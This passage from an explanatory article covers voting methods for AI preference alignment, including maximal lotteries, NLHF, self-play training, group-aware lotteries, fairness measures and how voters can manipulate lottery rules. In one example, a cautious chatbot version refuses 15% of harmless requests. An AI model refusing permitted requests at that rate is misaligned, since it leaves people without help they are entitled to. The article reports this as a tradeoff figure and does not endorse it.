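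The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Gölz and colleagues point out that the leaderboard fits its ranking with the same single-person model and shows new and highly ranked AI models more often than others, so the pairs are not a random sample. The result is a reason to check how sensitive the ranking is to the choice of pairs, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is wrong.

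### Do people answer like this?

A maximal lottery can be run without knowing β, although β affects what the rule guarantees. This helps because one comparison per person reveals little about β. A person with β = 5 and utilities of 0.2 and 0.4 chooses between the two options with the same probabilities as a person with β = 1 and utilities of 0 and 1, so we cannot use the data to distinguish careful people with mild preferences from careless people with strong ones.

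If β differs between people, the inequality still holds for each person with their own β. If β ranges from 2 to 5, using the steepest tangent and the smallest s gives a distortion of at most 3.28 for maximal lotteries, compared with 2.53 if everyone had β = 5. A few people who click at random remove this guarantee, because their answers contain no information about their utilities.

Differences in β also shift influence towards people who choose more consistently. Suppose 60% of people have β = 1 and prefer x by the full unit, while 40% have β = 5 and prefer y just as strongly. Then x produces more total welfare but receives only 44% of the votes. Annotators who work in a second language or judge an unfamiliar subject would lose influence this way even if their preferences were just as strong.

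The proof works for any symmetric curve that is steepest at a tie and flattens on both sides, not only the logistic one. The guaranteed factor is the slope at the tie divided by the average slope between a tie and the largest possible difference. If people pick their worst option over their best 1% of the time, the factor is 1.89 with normally distributed noise and 2.34 with the logistic curve.

A jump at the tie is a more serious problem. People who don't care which of two answers they get may still habitually pick, say, the shorter one, so their votes are consistent even though their preferences are weak. In the 101-person example, if everyone reliably picks X over an equally worthless rival because it is shorter, X again wins every head-to-head vote and the maximal lottery picks it for certain. A developer can test for this by showing annotators pairs that differ only in length, order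 or formatting. If the results are far from 50-50, the noise doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

Random comparisons also reveal the strength of a preference only up to a point. With β = 5, a person picks the better option 99.3% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, so a difference of 10 could raise that by less than one percentage point. The cap of 1 on utilities is therefore a real restriction on how much one person can have at stake. If some people's utilities go up to 10, rescaling them to fit the model multiplies β by 10, and the guarantee weakens from 2.53 to 25.

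As β grows without limit, answers become exact and the bound no longer guarantees anything. But β grows only with the logarithm of people's reliability. If someone picks their worst option over their best once in 1,000 comparisons, β is 6.9 and the bound is about 3.5. At one mistake in a million, the bound is still only 6.9. Alipour and Goyal raise a different doubt, that voters in this model respond to differences in utility while distortion measures ratios. If everyone values x at 0.02 and y at 0.01, x is twice as good, but with β = 5 it gets only 51% of the votes. Much of the worst-case loss comes from cases like this, where every option is worth close to nothing and a wrong choice does little harm.

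## How could a lottery become the policy of an AI system?

A developer can use noisy comparisons to get the vote shares needed to compute a maximal lottery. To base an assistant's behaviour on that lottery, the developer must also decide what people vote on, whose votes count and how often the system draws from it.

### What people vote on

People can vote on single responses, written principles or whole systems. Responses are the easiest to judge, but there are far too many of them. For example, a single summary of the French Revolution is unlikely to beat every other summary head to head. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest looking for the Smith set, the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. Such a group always exists, and for the French Revolution it might contain many good summaries. A maximal lottery draws only from this set, because a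 lottery that could draw from outside it would lose to one confined to the set.

Written principles make a much shorter list than possible answers. Constitutional AI trains a model to judge its own answers by such a list. Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing the principles is a way of combining people's preferences, and that someone still has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. People can rank ten principles in full, so rules that need complete rankings become practical. But a person who ranks a principle highly is guessing how the system will apply it. Any welfare guarantee covers the value people place on the principle as they understand it, which may differ from the value of the answers they later receive.

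A vote between whole systems can reject the system that gives better answers on some topics. Suppose everybody prefers assistant X on health questions and assistant Y on history questions, and 60% of questions are about health and 40% about history. X wins the overall comparison, so a vote between the two picks X and gives people the worse answer to every history question. Voting on the responses to each question would pick the better answer every time.

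However, some qualities show up only in a system's overall pattern of behaviour. Readers can't tell from one critical answer about a politician whether an assistant criticises one party more than another. Flanigan and Si's result on global priorities applies here, since comparisons of single cases can miss this kind of concern.

### Whose comparisons count

Most training data comes from paid annotators or volunteers, who may differ from the people who use the system. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but only 5% of annotators, and 90% of the group prefer response y to response x, while 55% of everyone else prefer x. Then 52.8% of annotators prefer x, but only 46% of users do. If the developer weighted the groups by their share of users, a maximal lottery would switch from always giving x to always giving y.

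An annotator who supplies half of the comparisons has half of the votes. Asking each person for the same number of comparisons avoids this, although it makes recruitment more expensive.

A language model combines many people's preferences even before any vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a model that has only learned to predict text to a random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote the training text, weighted by how much they wrote. The comparison is loose, since what people write needn't express their favourite answer, but it still matters for training because developers usually penalise a new policy for moving away from an earlier model.

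### One draw or many

Suppose the lottery gives option a 50%, option b 20% and option c 30%. The developer can draw once and train the system to follow the result everywhere, or the system can draw once for each user or once for each response. Every person has the same expected utility in all three cases, but the outcomes differ. With a single draw, there is a 30% chance that everybody gets c. With a draw for each response, a's share of 10,000 responses will usually fall between 49% and 51%. With a draw for each user, each person gets a consistent assistant, but it may differ from other people's.

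Making a new draw for each reply suits requests for stories or ideas. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of policies counters the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-scoring responses. For rules of conduct, new draws can make an assistant refuse a request in one reply and grant it in the next. They also let users try again until they get the answer they want. If a lottery gives a 1% chance to an answer that most people think the system should withhold, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

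Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can also undo the lottery. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer. In the three-way cycle from earlier, that answer is a, but 60% of voters prefer c to a. At temperature 0.5, if each option is a single word, the probabilities of a, b and c become 66%, 11% and 24%, and c beats the result 54% of the time. A developer who trains a lottery therefore has to run the model at the temperature used in training.

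### Training by self-play

With a handful of options, a linear program finds the maximal lottery. NLHF searches for it by training a language model against itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a version called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO):

1. Draw several responses to the same prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response by the average probability that a random person prefers it to the others in the batch.
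3. Use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable.
4. Repeat for many rounds, and return an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The last step matters when preferences form a cycle. If the current policy mostly gives a, then c scores best, so training moves the policy towards c. Then b scores best, then a again. The latest policy may keep cycling, but if training adapts well enough, the mixture settles, as the averaged lottery does in Shah's algorithm.

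The probabilities in step 2 come from a model trained on people's comparisons, because nobody can compare every pair of possible responses. People who are indifferent between two responses must still pick one, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF finds the maximal lottery if they do so at random. People who tend to pick whichever response comes first break this condition, so the developer should randomise the order.

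With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the game has exactly one equilibrium, as Halpern and colleagues report. Working out each player's best reply gives its form. Write P(y ≻ π) for the probability that a random person prefers y to a response drawn from the policy π, and τ for the strength of the penalty. Then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big)$$

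The RLHF solution has the same form, but it uses a fixed score for y where NLHF uses P(y ≻ π), which depends on what else the policy produces.

With only two responses, x and y, the equation has a simple solution. If a share R of people prefer x, the odds of x are its odds in the reference model multiplied by exp((R − 1/2)/τ). The table gives the probability of x for τ = 0.1:

| Share who prefer x | No penalty | Reference model gives x 50% | Reference model gives x 1% |
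|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 100% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.2% | 35.5% |

The penalty removes the jump at a tie, where a maximal lottery switches from one response to the other. But it also gives the reference model a lot of influence. If that model gives response x only 1% of the time, the trained policy gives x about a third of the time, even when nine people in ten prefer it. NLHF's distortion guarantee still holds in this case because it compares the policy only with others that are equally close to the reference model.

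### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested self-play on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked the model for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 artificial comparisons. To produce each comparison, they picked two colours at random, drew a member of an imaginary population and recorded which colour that member preferred. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with SPO, and used a third as RLHF's scoring model.

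| Imaginary population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five prefer blue to red; no other colours | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people, with green ranked directly below red | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle | Green always | About 33% for each colour |

RLHF switched from favouring blue to favouring red when green was added as an option, as the Borda count predicts. When the preferences formed a cycle, all three colours had equal Borda scores, so small chance differences in training determined which colour RLHF favoured. SPO found the maximal lottery each time.

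These experiments check that self-play solves a game with three options. SPO took the vote shares directly from the comparisons, so it did not have to predict preferences about unfamiliar responses. The researchers also made a tenth of each training batch an even sample of the three colours, which kept the model from overlooking any of them. Neither method penalised departures from the reference model.

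Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarise two earlier studies on ordinary text. Both started from people's judgements of written summaries and found that NLHF-style methods did better than RLHF. However, another language model, PaLM 2, judged the final summaries, so the results depend on how well its judgements match people's.

### When there are too many responses to list

Under the unit-sum assumption, guarantees weaken as the number of options grows, so they are useless when the options are all possible responses to a prompt. Ge and colleagues replace the number of options in the guarantees with d, the number of features that people care about. Their model, linear social choice, describes each response and each voter by d non-negative numbers, one per feature, that add up to 1. To get a voter's utility for a response, multiply the voter's number for each feature by the response's number and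 add the results. Suppose the features are accuracy, warmth and brevity. A voter with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.39 from a response rated 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

The rule adapts the Stable Lottery Rule. Half the time it draws a committee of √d responses from a stable lottery and picks one member at random. The other half can't be a uniform pick, because a list with a thousand copies of a bad answer would then give that answer nearly every time. Instead, the rule mixes the responses so that the product of the mixture's d average features is as large as possible. Every voter then gets an expected utility of at least 1/d:

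1. Let x be the mixture's average features and v a voter's weights. The model assumes that v is itself an average of some responses' features. At the best mixture, moving slightly towards v can't raise the product, and this condition works out as Σ vᵢ/xᵢ ≤ d.
2. The voter's weights add up to 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, 1 = (Σ vᵢ)² ≤ (Σ vᵢ/xᵢ)(Σ vᵢxᵢ).
3. The first factor is at most d, so the voter's utility Σ vᵢxᵢ is at least 1/d.

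The rest of the proof is the same as for the Stable Lottery Rule, with d in place of m, so the distortion is at most 2√d. No lottery can improve on order √d.

If the developer knows only the rankings and not the features, they can use a stable committee of 2d responses. The proof above implies that some response always has an average utility of at least 1/d, so the committee loses at most half of the best response's welfare. Picking one member at random then gives a distortion of at most 4d.

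| What the developer has | Lottery | Fixed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and features | at most 2√d | between order d² and order d³ |
| Rankings only | at most 4d | no bound in d known |

With a million possible responses and 25 features, the original Stable Lottery Rule guarantees a factor of 2,000. The linear version guarantees a factor of 10 when the features are known and 100 when they are not. Adding duplicate responses changes none of these figures. The harmonic rule has no guarantee that depends only on the number of features, because copying bad responses increases the share of points they receive.

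The bounds are less impressive for the features that language models use internally, which often number a thousand or more. With 1,024 features, they are 64 and 4,096. The model also has no negative weights, so representing a voter who dislikes flattery requires a separate feature for its absence. It assumes that each voter's values match some blend of the available responses, which excludes people whom no response satisfies.

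Ge and colleagues also computed the best lottery for a given set of votes, and tested this method on film ratings and a survey of opinions about abortion. In both tests, the worst-case loss fell as they used more features, although the general lower bound rises with the number of features, d. Each test involved 100 people, but the first covered only 25 films and the second only five statements, so the results are weak evidence about long lists of responses.

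### Behaviour that unfolds over many steps

An AI agent that plans a trip makes a series of choices, and early ones limit later ones. Computer scientists model this as a Markov decision process. In each state, the system takes an action, which leads to a new state with certain probabilities. Each person assigns a reward to each action in each state. A policy sets the probability of every action in every state, so there are infinitely many policies, too many for anyone to rank.

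In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) measure volume instead of counting options. They describe each policy by a list of how often, on average, the system takes each action in each state. Together these lists form a high-dimensional solid with flat sides. A policy is in a person's top 10% if at most a tenth of the solid's volume gives that person a higher expected reward. Approval voting and the Borda count then carry over to policies. Multiplying one person's rewards by a thousand doesn't affect the result, because it doesn't change which policies that person prefers.

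A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so a flat cut separates the policies that the person likes more than a given policy from those they like less. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass of such a solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. The policy at the centre is therefore at least as good for each person as 37% of all policies, however many people there are. Like a uniform pick, this policy ignores everyone's preferences, so it only sets a minimum standard for methods that use them.

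The set of frequencies that policies can produce is convex, so the average of two policies' frequencies also belongs to some policy. Drawing one of two policies at the start therefore gives everybody the same expected reward as some single policy that randomises at each step. This holds only if the state includes everything that affects the rewards. For a chatbot, the state has to include the conversation so far, or the system could contradict itself halfway through.

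### The case against one lottery for everybody

All the rules so far give everyone the same lottery. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite favourites among two responses, and each person values their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Any shared lottery gives an average utility of 1/2. A policy that depends on the user's group can give each user their favourite, which raises the average to 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this example to argue that systems with user accounts should adapt to the information they hold about the user.

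Training a separate lottery for each group works if nobody belongs to two groups. But a person can be over 60, a parent and a nurse, and each group may call for a different lottery. Ten such yes-or-no traits produce up to 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any data. The method of Brodkey and colleagues, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), needs only one lottery and one weight for each trait:

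1. When a user arrives, GLHF mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with larger weights.
2. The user compares two responses.
3. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards responses that do well against the mixture, and gains weight if its lottery did better than the mixture.
4. After the last user, the final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

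With enough data, no fixed lottery can beat the final policy by much within any group. The inequality that bounds NLHF's distortion by K(β) then applies within each group, relative to that group's best fixed lottery. If a group's members nearly agree, a sharper bound gives a much better guarantee. Suppose β = 5 and a group's best lottery gives its members an average utility of 0.80, while their individual favourites would give 0.84. K(5) is 2.53, so the general bound guarantees an average of only 0.32. The sharper bound subtracts 1.53 times the 0.04 gap from 0.80 and guarantees 0.74.

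With four options, six groups and 95% confidence, the formula in Brodkey and colleagues requires about two million comparisons to keep the possible margin of defeat below 0.1 for a group that makes up a tenth of users. That assumes the better of their two ways of choosing pairs, in which one response always comes from the current policy. Choosing pairs uniformly at random multiplies the data needed by half the number of options, so it takes twice as much data with four options and ten times as much with 20.

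### Coffee and blue skies

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a public tasting in which people rated four coffees. After setting aside a sample for choosing groups, they treated the remaining 3,369 people's ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. The six groups were everyone together and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue.

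The table gives the mean worst-group distortion, which is the largest distortion among the groups in each run, averaged over runs. Distortion here compares each policy with the group's best fixed lottery, using the actual ratings rather than the worst case over possible utilities.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
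| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Comparing the two versions of GLHF suggests that the gain comes from knowing the groups. But in the coffee test, giving each option an equal chance also did better than NLHF, although it ignores what people said. The population-wide methods raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The setup also favours even lotteries, because every policy had to stay close to equal probabilities and could give any one coffee a probability of at most about 73%. In the sky test, equal chances were a poor choice because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

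The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, and they describe both studies as exploratory. The main tests also used exact comparisons, which the theory's guarantees do not cover. GLHF still outperformed NLHF when they added Bradley-Terry noise, although one version of GLHF did slightly worse than an equal chance on coffee when the noise was strong.

Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to users can narrow the information people receive and reinforce the views they already have. It also doesn't help with decisions that affect third parties. For example, if an assistant follows each user's favourite rule on whether to help write insulting messages, the recipients have no say.

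### One lottery that protects every group

Sometimes the developer can't observe a user's group, or wants one policy for all users. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a lottery that holds up when the mix of users changes, by making its worst result against any rival as good as possible over a range of group weights. A setting ρ controls this range, from only the weights in the data at ρ = 0, which gives a maximal lottery, to all possible weights at ρ = 1.

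In an example based on theirs, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, by 80% to 20% in each case. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences, except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1. If 60% of users speak English, model 1 beats both rivals overall, so the maximal lottery always picks it, even though only 20% of Spanish speakers prefer it to model 3. The robust lottery with ρ = 1 picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. Its lowest win rate against any model in either group is 40%.

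Model 2 gets a third of the probability even though both groups prefer model 1 to it, because it beats model 3, which Spanish speakers prefer to model 1. The robust lottery limits how badly it can lose to any rival within a group, which may not give the group the models it likes. If the system knew each user's language, it could give English speakers model 1 and Spanish speakers an equal mixture of all three, and no rival would then win more than half the time in either group.

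Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to votes from the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, higher values of ρ raised the win rate in the worst-off groups and lowered it modestly in the best-off ones.

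These are lotteries over finished models, which the paper uses for evaluation. A company could run one by sending each request to a randomly chosen model, and the linear program can include a limit on average cost. With ρ = 1, however, a group with 1% of users affects the result as much as one with 60%, so who gets protection depends on ρ and on how the groups are chosen.

### Keeping every view's share

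Another objection to maximal lotteries is that when there are only two responses, they always choose the one that a bare majority prefers, as does RLHF without a penalty. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, want a policy that chooses each response with a probability of at least some fixed fraction of its share of first choices. Random dictatorship gives each response its full share, but no method can learn those probabilities from head-to-head votes alone.

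The share of voters who prefer one option to another, taken for every pair of options, does not determine how many voters rank each option first. Suppose that in one electorate half the voters rank a over b over c and half rank c over b over a, while in another half rank a over c over b and half rank b over c over a. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both electorates, so any method that uses only these shares must return the same lottery for both, even though b is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the voters in the second.

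The head-to-head results still limit what the first-choice shares can be. People whose favourite is a also prefer a to each rival, so their share can't exceed a's worst head-to-head result. In the three-way cycle, these limits are 40% for a, 35% for b and 25% for c. They add up to 100%, so the first-choice shares must equal them. In the 100-person example, the limits are 40%, 60% and 35%, so B's share could be anything from 25% to 60%. Kim and colleagues estimate the set of possible shares from the comparisons and build a policy close to it, without asking which group anyone belongs to. An adjustable setting moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

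### Is any deployed system known to work this way?

None of these studies names a deployed AI system that sets its behaviour by a voting lottery. In their June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues list drawing from a mixture of policies as one way to serve people with different values, alongside showing several answers or writing a consensus statement. They give no example of a company that draws from a mixture of policies for this purpose.

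The welfare argument for switching from RLHF to NLHF has also become narrower. Brodkey and colleagues report a 2026 result by Kazusato Oko and co-authors on a version of RLHF that caps the fitted scores. Its distortion, like NLHF's, grows only in proportion to β if both responses in each comparison come from the reference model. For a developer who collects comparisons that way and caps the scores, training a lottery instead would reduce worst-case distortion by at most a constant factor. The remaining reasons to train a lottery come from the colour experiments, where RLHF broke a cycle arbitrarily and changed its answer when a third colour was added.

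## Who can lose from the draw, and can people game it?

A lottery can give people fair chances and still produce a result that treats some of them badly. If 10% of voters favour one response, random dictatorship picks it with probability 10%. Each member of this group has as much influence as anyone else before the draw, but there is a 90% chance that a single draw will pick something other than the group's favourite.

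### Fair chances and bad results

If the same 90% of voters always agree, majority rule never gives the other 10% what they want. Under random dictatorship, the minority has an 88% chance of getting its favourite at least once in 20 separate decisions. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) note in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* that choosing officials by lot was widely seen as a principal feature of Athenian democracy. In their 2015 paper on maximal lotteries, Brandl and colleagues quote a writer who thinks nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but adds that the public must be consulted before anyone uses one.

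A person who receives a harmful answer gains nothing from knowing that the draw could have gone differently. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, objects that chance, rather than the voters' preferences, makes the final choice, which seems worst when the ballots show a clear winner.

A lottery can also treat users unequally, since two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Flanigan and Si list equal treatment among the global priorities that comparing individual responses may not reveal, so a developer has to ask people separately whether they object to the lottery itself.

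### Proportional fairness

Ebadian and colleagues use a measure called proportional fairness, which researchers first developed for communication networks. Take a lottery p and some option a. For each of the n voters, divide the utility of a by the voter's expected utility under p, then average these ratios. The measure is the highest such average over all options:

$$\mathrm{PF}(p)=\max_a\ \frac1n\sum_i\frac{u_i(a)}{u_i(p)}$$

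The best possible value is 1. The ratio is infinite if a voter values some option but has zero expected utility under p, so a lottery with a finite value gives positive expected utility to every voter who values at least one option. Like Nash welfare, the measure doesn't require voters' utilities to be on a common scale.

For given rankings, a voter's ratio for a is largest if the voter values a and everything above it equally, and the rest at nothing. The ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that p picks a or something the voter ranks higher. In the 100-person example, this gives the following worst cases:

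| Lottery | A | B | C | Proportional fairness, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% | unlimited |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 25% | 35% | 2.20 |
| Uniform pick | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.88 |
| Fairest lottery | 32.4% | 34.7% | 32.9% | 1.83 |

The maximal lottery fails because the 40 people who rank A first may value nothing else.

Ebadian and colleagues prove that some lottery always keeps the worst case within their bound for Nash welfare, 2(1 + ln 2m) with m options:

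1. Let an opponent choose an option a to make the average ratio as large as possible. By the minimax theorem, the developer may see the opponent's lottery z before replying.
2. The developer replies with a lottery that follows z half the time and picks uniformly otherwise. Each option's probability under z is then at most twice its probability under the reply.
3. Go down one voter's ranking, and let T_j be the probability that the reply gives to the top j options. The opponent's expected ratio is at most 2 times the sum of (T_j − T_{j−1})/T_j. The first term of the sum is 1, and the others add up to at most ln(1/T_1).
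4. The uniform half makes T_1 at least 1/(2m), which gives the bound.

The half of the probability that is spread equally over all options appears only in the proof. A standard optimisation method can find the fairest lottery, which never needs to include an option if there is another one that everybody prefers to it.

If a lottery's worst case is α and a share s of voters rank the same set of options above all others, in any order, the lottery gives that set a total probability of at least s/α. The protection also applies when the probabilities are shares of a budget. A group with a share s of the voters could not make every member more than α times as well off by taking the same share of the money and spending it separately.

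This protection can give a group more than its proportional share of the probability. With two options, the fairest lottery makes each option's probability proportional to the square root of its votes. A 90-to-10 vote gives 75% and 25%, and a 99-to-1 vote gives 91% and 9%. The lone voter gets about nine times a proportional share because the other 99 may be nearly indifferent. The lottery gives that voter's choice the same 9% even if it is a harmful response.

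No rule that sees only rankings can guarantee much for the worst-off person. Suppose ten equal groups have different favourites and all rank X second. Every lottery gives at least one group's favourite a probability of 10% or less. If that group values its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, its members expect at most 0.1. If the other groups value both X and their own favourites at 1, a coin toss between X and that group's favourite would give everybody at least 0.5. Ebadian and colleagues show that this gap grows in proportion to the number of options.

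### Options that almost nobody wants

The harmonic rule and the Stable Lottery Rule each pick an option uniformly at random with probability 1/2, so each of m options has at least a 1/(2m) chance of being chosen. With four options, an insulting reply that all 100 people ranked last would still have at least a 12.5% chance under either rule.

A developer can shrink the uniform part. If the rule picks uniformly with probability ε, and the committee size adjusts to suit, the earlier proof gives a distortion of at most √(m/(ε(1 − ε))) under the unit-sum assumption. For 100 options:

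| Uniform share | Chance of an option that everyone ranks last | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 33 |
| 1% | 0.01% | about 100 |

At a share of 1%, the guarantee is no better than that of a uniform pick. Ebadian and colleagues mention another repair, which moves probability from an option to another that everybody prefers. This never worsens the distortion, but a single voter who ranks the insulting reply first can block it.

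Screening options before the vote avoids that obstacle. It also shortens the list, which improves the unit-sum bound, but the bound then compares the lottery only with the options that remain. Screening gives power to whoever draws up the list. That person can influence the result by adding options as well as removing them, because under a maximal lottery a new option can make a losing option more likely to be chosen.

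Random dictatorship needs screening too, because a dangerous response needs only one first-place vote to have a chance.

### Lotteries that everyone accepts

A stricter approach is to use a lottery only if every stakeholder accepts it. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), each stakeholder has a private score for every option and a minimum standard. Stakeholders accept a lottery if its expected score meets their standard, and reveal only whether they accept it.

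A mix of options can meet requirements that no single option meets. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, describe two versions of a chatbot. The cautious one gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive one has rates of 0.9% and 3%. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer allows at most 10% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one meets both, with rates of 0.46% and 9.6%.

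Choo and colleagues find a stakeholder's limit by mixing an option the stakeholder accepts with one they reject, and varying the mixture until the answer changes. With m options, m − 1 such turning points normally determine which lotteries the stakeholder accepts. The method does this only for stakeholders who reject the current proposal, which reduces the number of questions.

There may be no lottery that every stakeholder accepts. If a regulator also limits harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58.3%. In such cases, Teh and Goldberg minimise the lottery's distance from the stakeholders' limits. Here, minimising the largest distance sends 66.7% of conversations to the cautious version, which gives 0.37% harmful replies and 11% refusals. The distance is measured in shares of conversations, so it doesn't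 reflect whether the extra harm matters more than the extra refusals.

This approach gives everyone a veto, including people with unreasonable standards. It also gives people a reason to overstate their standards. For example, without the regulator, if the customer claims to tolerate only 9% refusals, the only acceptable mixture is half and half.

### Comparing lotteries without adding up utilities

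Whether someone gains by misreporting can depend on their utilities, which the ballots don't show. Stochastic dominance is a test that doesn't require them. A lottery p stochastically dominates q for a voter if, for every r, p gives the voter's top r options at least as much total probability as q does. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, note that this is equivalent to p having at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function consistent with the voter's ranking.

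To see why, write u_r for the utility of the voter's r-th choice, P_r for the probability that p gives to the top r choices, and u_{m+1} = 0. Then

$$u(p)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}(u_r-u_{r+1})\,P_r$$

The gaps between neighbouring utilities are never negative, so raising any P_r can't reduce the total. Conversely, if q gives more probability to the top r options for some r, a voter who values those options at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers q.

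The test compares lotteries for one voter at a time, so it doesn't require weighing one person's utility against another's. But it can't rank many pairs of lotteries. For a voter who ranks a over b over c, getting b for certain neither dominates nor is dominated by an equal chance of all three, because the better choice depends on how much the voter likes b compared with a and c.

### Gibbard's theorem

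A rule is strategyproof in the strong sense if a truthful ranking always gives the voter a lottery that stochastically dominates any they could get by lying. Random dictatorship meets this condition because a ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and the voter then does best by having listed their true first choice. The harmonic rule also meets it, because each position on a ballot adds a fixed amount of probability to the option listed there, so a false order only moves larger amounts to options the voter likes less.

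Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that few such rules exist. Suppose there are at least three options and no ties, and the rule must never pick an option that everybody ranks below some other one. Then the only rules that reward honesty in the strong sense are random dictatorships, which give each voter a fixed chance of deciding. If all voters must count equally, each must have the same chance. The theorem doesn't apply to the harmonic rule, which sometimes picks an option that everybody ranks below another. Changing the rule to move the probability of such picks to other options would therefore give some voter a reason to lie.

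Lederer also reports Jean-Pierre Benoît's result that every rule of this kind, which gives voters no reason to lie, can pick an option that all voters but one rank last. These rules are also less fair. According to Ebadian and colleagues, none has a proportional-fairness bound better than order √m for m options, compared with order log m when voters are sure to be truthful.

Lederer studies voting rules that need to make honesty the best choice for only some voters. One of his rules picks an option for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Suppose k = 1, and of 100 voters 98 rank x first, one ranks z first, and you rank y over x over z. If you vote honestly, y and z each have a 1% chance. If you rank x first, x wins for certain, so you lose the chance of y but also avoid z. You gain from lying only if you prefer x to z by more than you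 prefer y to x. For general k, voters have no reason to lie if they prefer their first choice to their second by at least k times as much as they prefer their second to their last.

### Gaming a maximal lottery

In the three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If there are 100 voters, the 35 who rank b over c over a can therefore lower a's probability by reporting c over b over a, which shrinks b's reported lead over c. The table shows what happens if some of them do this.

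| Voters who misreport | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 49.0% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| 26 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Even one voter gains by lying, whatever their utilities, because both b and c become more likely to win. If 24 voters lie, the group's last choice has almost no chance of winning. If 26 lie, c beats both rivals and wins outright, which hurts anyone in the group who cared mainly about b. A campaign that can't count its supporters closely may therefore persuade too many of them to lie.

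If the developer collects only pairwise comparisons, a person can lie by reversing a single answer. A paid annotator who judges a few random pairs has little reason to work this out, but a company that wants its preferred answer to win could instruct many people to do it.

*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) describes maximal lotteries as rather manipulable. It cites a result that voters can manipulate them in most elections where every option loses head-to-head to at least one rival, assuming that voters comparing two lotteries prefer the one more likely to draw the better option.

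When there is a Condorcet winner, lying is a gamble. In the 100-person example, B is certain to win if everyone votes honestly. If the 35 people who rank C over B over A instead put B last, they create a cycle, and the lottery becomes 30% A, 20% B and 50% C. They gain on average only if the value they place on B is less than 62.5% of the way from A's to C's.

Gibbard's condition rules out this kind of lie too. Brandt and Lederer study a weaker condition, which rules out only lies that help the voter under every utility function consistent with their true ranking. Many more rules satisfy it, including one that picks each option with probability proportional to the square of its number of first choices. On the 100-person ballots, this gives the options probabilities of 46%, 18% and 36%. Higher powers bring the result as close to plurality as desired. Maximal lotteries fail even the weaker condition,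 as the cycle shows.

### When people are indifferent

People are likely to rank AI responses as tied when the responses differ by a few words. Random dictatorship then needs a way to choose among the selected voter's favourites. Random serial dictatorship puts voters in a random order and lets each one narrow the remaining options to those they like best. Voters still can't gain by misreporting their rankings, but the rule can produce a lottery when another would be better for some voters and worse for none.

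Brandl and colleagues' 2016 paper gives an example with four voters:

- The first likes a and c equally, and better than b and d.
- The second likes b and d equally, and better than a and c.
- The third likes a and d best, then b, then c.
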